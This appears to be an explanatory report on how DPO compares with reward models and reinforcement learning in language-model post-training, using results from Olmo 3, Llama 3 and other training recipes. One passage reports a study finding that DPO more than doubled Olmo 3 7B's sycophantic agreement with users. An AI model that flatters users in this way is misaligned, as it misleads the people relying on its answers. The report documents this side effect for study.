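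They trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then measured accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Training data | Familiar: reward model | Familiar: implicit reward | Unfamiliar: reward model | Unfamiliar: implicit reward |
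|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, neither method was consistently better. On unfamiliar data, the reward model averaged 1 to 5 points higher in all nine combinations of model and training set. It also did better when only the prompts or only the source of the answers changed, though these two tests covered only Gemma-2B.

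The implicit reward did better on some individual tests. With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, it was about 1 point more accurate than the reward model on two of the five other datasets, and it scored 60.1% on RewardBench against the reward model's 56.3%. After training on UltraFeedback, the reward model scored higher on RewardBench, at 69.4% against 63.8%.

A less accurate implicit reward matters most when a developer uses it to label new data. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, labelling the new answers with either a separate reward model or the implicit reward. In their test, new answers added little without accurate labels. Offline DPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%, which the two further rounds raised to 13.9% with the reward model's labels but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

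Razin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards did better than reward models on maths and code, but in Lin and colleagues' test of reasoning questions, the reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. Both groups trained on UltraFeedback, so the training data alone can't explain the disagreement. On familiar data, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, while Lin and colleagues found almost none, possibly because they chose DPO's settings to make its implicit reward as accurate as possible.

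## Where developers use DPO and where they use reinforcement learning

Developers' choices of training method are some evidence of what works beyond small experiments, but weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. A published recipe shows that a method was good enough for one developer's data, staff and budget, but few developers run the alternative for comparison. Developers also copy one another, so several models with the same training stages may all follow from one developer's decision.

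### From Zephyr to Llama 3

Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, most open models described as aligned had only gone through SFT. He credits two models from that autumn, Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2, with setting off a lot of research on DPO. UltraFeedback also helped by giving small groups a large set of preference pairs labelled by a language model. He says most DPO training still uses labels from a strong model, not from people.

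Meta's change of method is more informative because Meta already had a working PPO system. It trained Llama 2 in 2023 with repeated rounds of answer selection and PPO, then replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3, released in July 2024. Lambert and Timbers outline each round of Llama 3's training as follows.

1. Meta trained a reward model on preference data.
2. The best models so far wrote several answers to each prompt.
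3. The reward model scored the answers, and Meta kept the best ones.
4. Meta ran SFT on those answers.
5. Meta ran DPO on preference pairs.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, using the best models from each round to start the next. It used no online reinforcement learning, so the reward model only filtered answers. Llama 3 therefore shows that a large developer could do without PPO, but not that it could do without a reward model. This method also differs from the offline DPO of 2023 because every round began with answers from newer models.

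### What DPO added to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, used both methods, starting with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute kept this order for the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and for Olmo 3. Many of the same people worked on these projects, so the three recipes aren't independent evidence for DPO. The developers still had to retune the settings for OLMo 2, which needed much higher learning rates than the earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. They tried five learning rates for DPO on the 32-billion-parameter model.

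Ettinger and colleagues published scores for Olmo 3 after every stage. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. The table gives simple averages of these scores over 20 benchmarks for Instruct and 17 for Think.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 7B | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Instruct, 32B | 52.1 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
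| Think, 7B | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Think, 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 (76.3 after a longer run) |

DPO accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement after SFT in the Instruct models, but less than half in the Think models. Its share is 30% in the largest Think model and would probably have been smaller with more reinforcement learning, because scores were still rising when the developers stopped for lack of computing power.

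The two stages also improved different things, as the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model show.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | First reinforcement learning run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (instructions a program can check) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
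| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO slightly lowered the score on IFBench, and reinforcement learning then nearly doubled it. On open-ended requests, DPO added 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning erased that gain, even though its rewards included a language model's grades for chat answers.

These figures don't show whether the model needed both stages. To test this, Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model without DPO and averaged scores across ten benchmarks.

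| Stages | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Running DPO before reinforcement learning still raised the final average score by 2.2 points. DPO alone also beat reinforcement learning alone, but the two learned from different data. DPO used answers from other models, while reinforcement learning used the policy's own answers and stopped after 1,000 steps. Each score comes from a single evaluation. The noise the researchers measured on individual tests implies an error of only about 0.2 points in such an average, but a second training run might differ by more.

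Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether DPO only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. With up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO version still solved more problems than the SFT version. This makes DPO useful preparation for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

### How much depended on the pairs

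The preference pairs for the Think models contrasted answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a very small one. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of 70.3. More SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered that score to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. As the delta learning hypothesis predicts, the model could still learn from the contrast between answers even though it had little left to learn by imitating the chosen ones.

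For the Instruct models, the developers first tried to update an older method, in which a GPT model judges answers from a pool of models. A development model scored 51.9 before DPO. Training it on the preference data from OLMo 2 raised this to 55.5, while new data made with a better judge and stronger models in the pool raised it to 55.4. The developers suspect that the new answers were all so good that those in each pair differed little. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the score to 57.4. Combining those pairs with pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models raised it to 60.4.

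The gain from DPO ranged from 3.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the data. By comparison, PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 0.7 points in Ivison and colleagues' 2024 experiments, though on different benchmarks. Lambert likewise argues, more generally, that the base model and the data matter far more than the choice of DPO variant.

Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so the developers treated dataset size as another setting to tune.

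The model that scored best after DPO also wasn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In the chat data, chosen answers were often hundreds of tokens longer than rejected ones, so the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter made the model more concise but lowered its scores, especially in maths. After reinforcement learning, the concise model scored higher than the one trained without the filter. The researchers suggest it made better use of the 8,000 tokens that the 7-billion-parameter model could write per answer at that stage.

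Benchmark averages can miss side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase. Training only on pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT.

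### Other recent recipes with DPO

Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 are both recent reasoning models that use DPO. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 (July 2025) with SFT and then DPO on written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues note that SmolLM3 had no reinforcement learning stage and that most other open reasoning projects skipped preference training.

Lambert describes two further variants from late 2025. For LFM2, Liquid AI used length-normalised DPO on semi-online data before a final stage with verifiable rewards. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with binary classifier optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. NVIDIA ran both in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model. DPO was originally meant to work without the fresher answers that Liquid AI added or the separate reward model that NVIDIA used.

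DPO was still in use in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained with online DPO at a beta of 0.1. The developers took the prompts from Olmo 3's public preference dataset but replaced its answers with ones the policy generated. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model judged these answers, and it did at least as well on outside tests as the much larger judge they had used for offline pairs. DPO covered general qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and a separate stage of self-distillation then aligned the models with the project's charter.

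*Keepace.ai* (2026) describes a more modest use of DPO. Its developers adapted Qwen3.5-27B to questions about sport and health, first with SFT and then with DPO plus an SFT term to keep the model close to its specialist training. A company like this starts with a model that another developer has already trained extensively, and it mainly needs to adjust how the model answers.

### Recipes that centre on reinforcement learning

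DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training in January 2025. Lambert and Timbers don't mention DPO in most of the prominent recipes they have outlined since then.

| Model | Date | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Short SFT; reinforcement learning on reasoning; SFT on selected answers; more reinforcement learning |
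| MiMo Flash V2 | January 2026 | SFT; about six specialist models; distillation into one |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | SFT on text; reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT; reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models; distillation into one |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT; two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
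| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs; SFT on their answers; more reinforcement learning |

Moonshot AI's own report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), also presents joint reinforcement learning on text and images as a central technique. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on that model's successor, Moonshot has since moved to distillation as well, with nine specialist models trained by reinforcement learning as the teachers.

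A developer may have used DPO even if the outline of its training doesn't mention it. For instance, MiMo's specialist models went through what Lambert and Timbers call older-style post-training, which could include a DPO stage.

The distillation in these recipes is on-policy. The developer first trains specialists in areas such as maths, programming and agent tasks, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general model, the student, then writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. For a specialist $\pi_T$, the student minimises

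$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the KL penalty from classical RLHF with the specialist in place of the reference model and no reward term. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the specialist gives it 5%, the log ratio is 2.3, and training tends to make the token less likely. The student gets such a signal at every token, whereas a preference pair gives DPO one label for two whole answers.

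Lambert and Timbers think developers adopted this method partly because reinforcement learning on many subjects at once is expensive and eventually makes some abilities worse as it improves others. Training separate specialists also lets several teams work in parallel. The evidence from Olmo 3 on this conflict between subjects is mixed. Training on a mixture gave lower rewards in each subject than training on that subject alone, but the model trained on the mixture did as well or better on the final benchmarks.

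### Why the largest developers moved away from DPO

One explanation is that developers now optimise for something different. Preference pairs suit feedback on tone or helpfulness, but a unit test can grade any number of new programs without human labels. The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation, since reinforcement learning produced its largest gains where a program could check the answer.

Developers can also use DPO with verifiable rewards, and online DPO matched GRPO on maths in Meta's 2025 study. Verifiable rewards explain why developers want the policy to write new answers during training and why they rely less on reward models trained on human preferences, but not why they chose GRPO over online DPO.

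Resources are another possible reason. Lambert believes that most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance than DPO. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning took more than 100 times as many GPU-hours as one DPO run, which puts it out of reach for many smaller groups. But Meta and NVIDIA had ample resources when they used DPO for Llama 3 and Nemotron 3, so resources alone can't explain the pattern. The change in NVIDIA's recipe between December 2025 and June 2026 suggests that the available methods changed too.

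Lambert suggests, as a third explanation, that DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models and leave the starting policy with an uneven distribution over answers. Olmo 3's SFT data came from several models, including QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. However, nobody has tested the idea by running the same DPO stage on a model fine-tuned on one teacher's data and on another fine-tuned on data from many teachers.

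The source of the chosen answers may also matter. The Olmo pairs contained answers from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2 on the ten benchmarks where the Olmo development model scored 70.3. A frontier lab has no stronger model to take answers from. It could still pair its own good answers with worse ones, so DPO would be less attractive to it but still useful.

As of 2026, Lambert thinks that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that it may help less in cleaner recipes. He presents his explanations as hypotheses. He knows from working on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 what DPO can do in an open recipe, but his view of the best models depends more on what other laboratories choose to publish.

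Closed laboratories publish very little about when they use DPO or reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers write that closed recipes used many stages of RLHF in 2024, but their survey of frontier recipes doesn't outline one for any recent GPT, Claude or Gemini model. OpenAI offers DPO to its customers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026), researchers used this service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs, choosing beta themselves and doing no SFT beforehand. OpenAI evidently considers DPO practical for customers with small datasets, but we can't infer from the service how OpenAI trains its own models.
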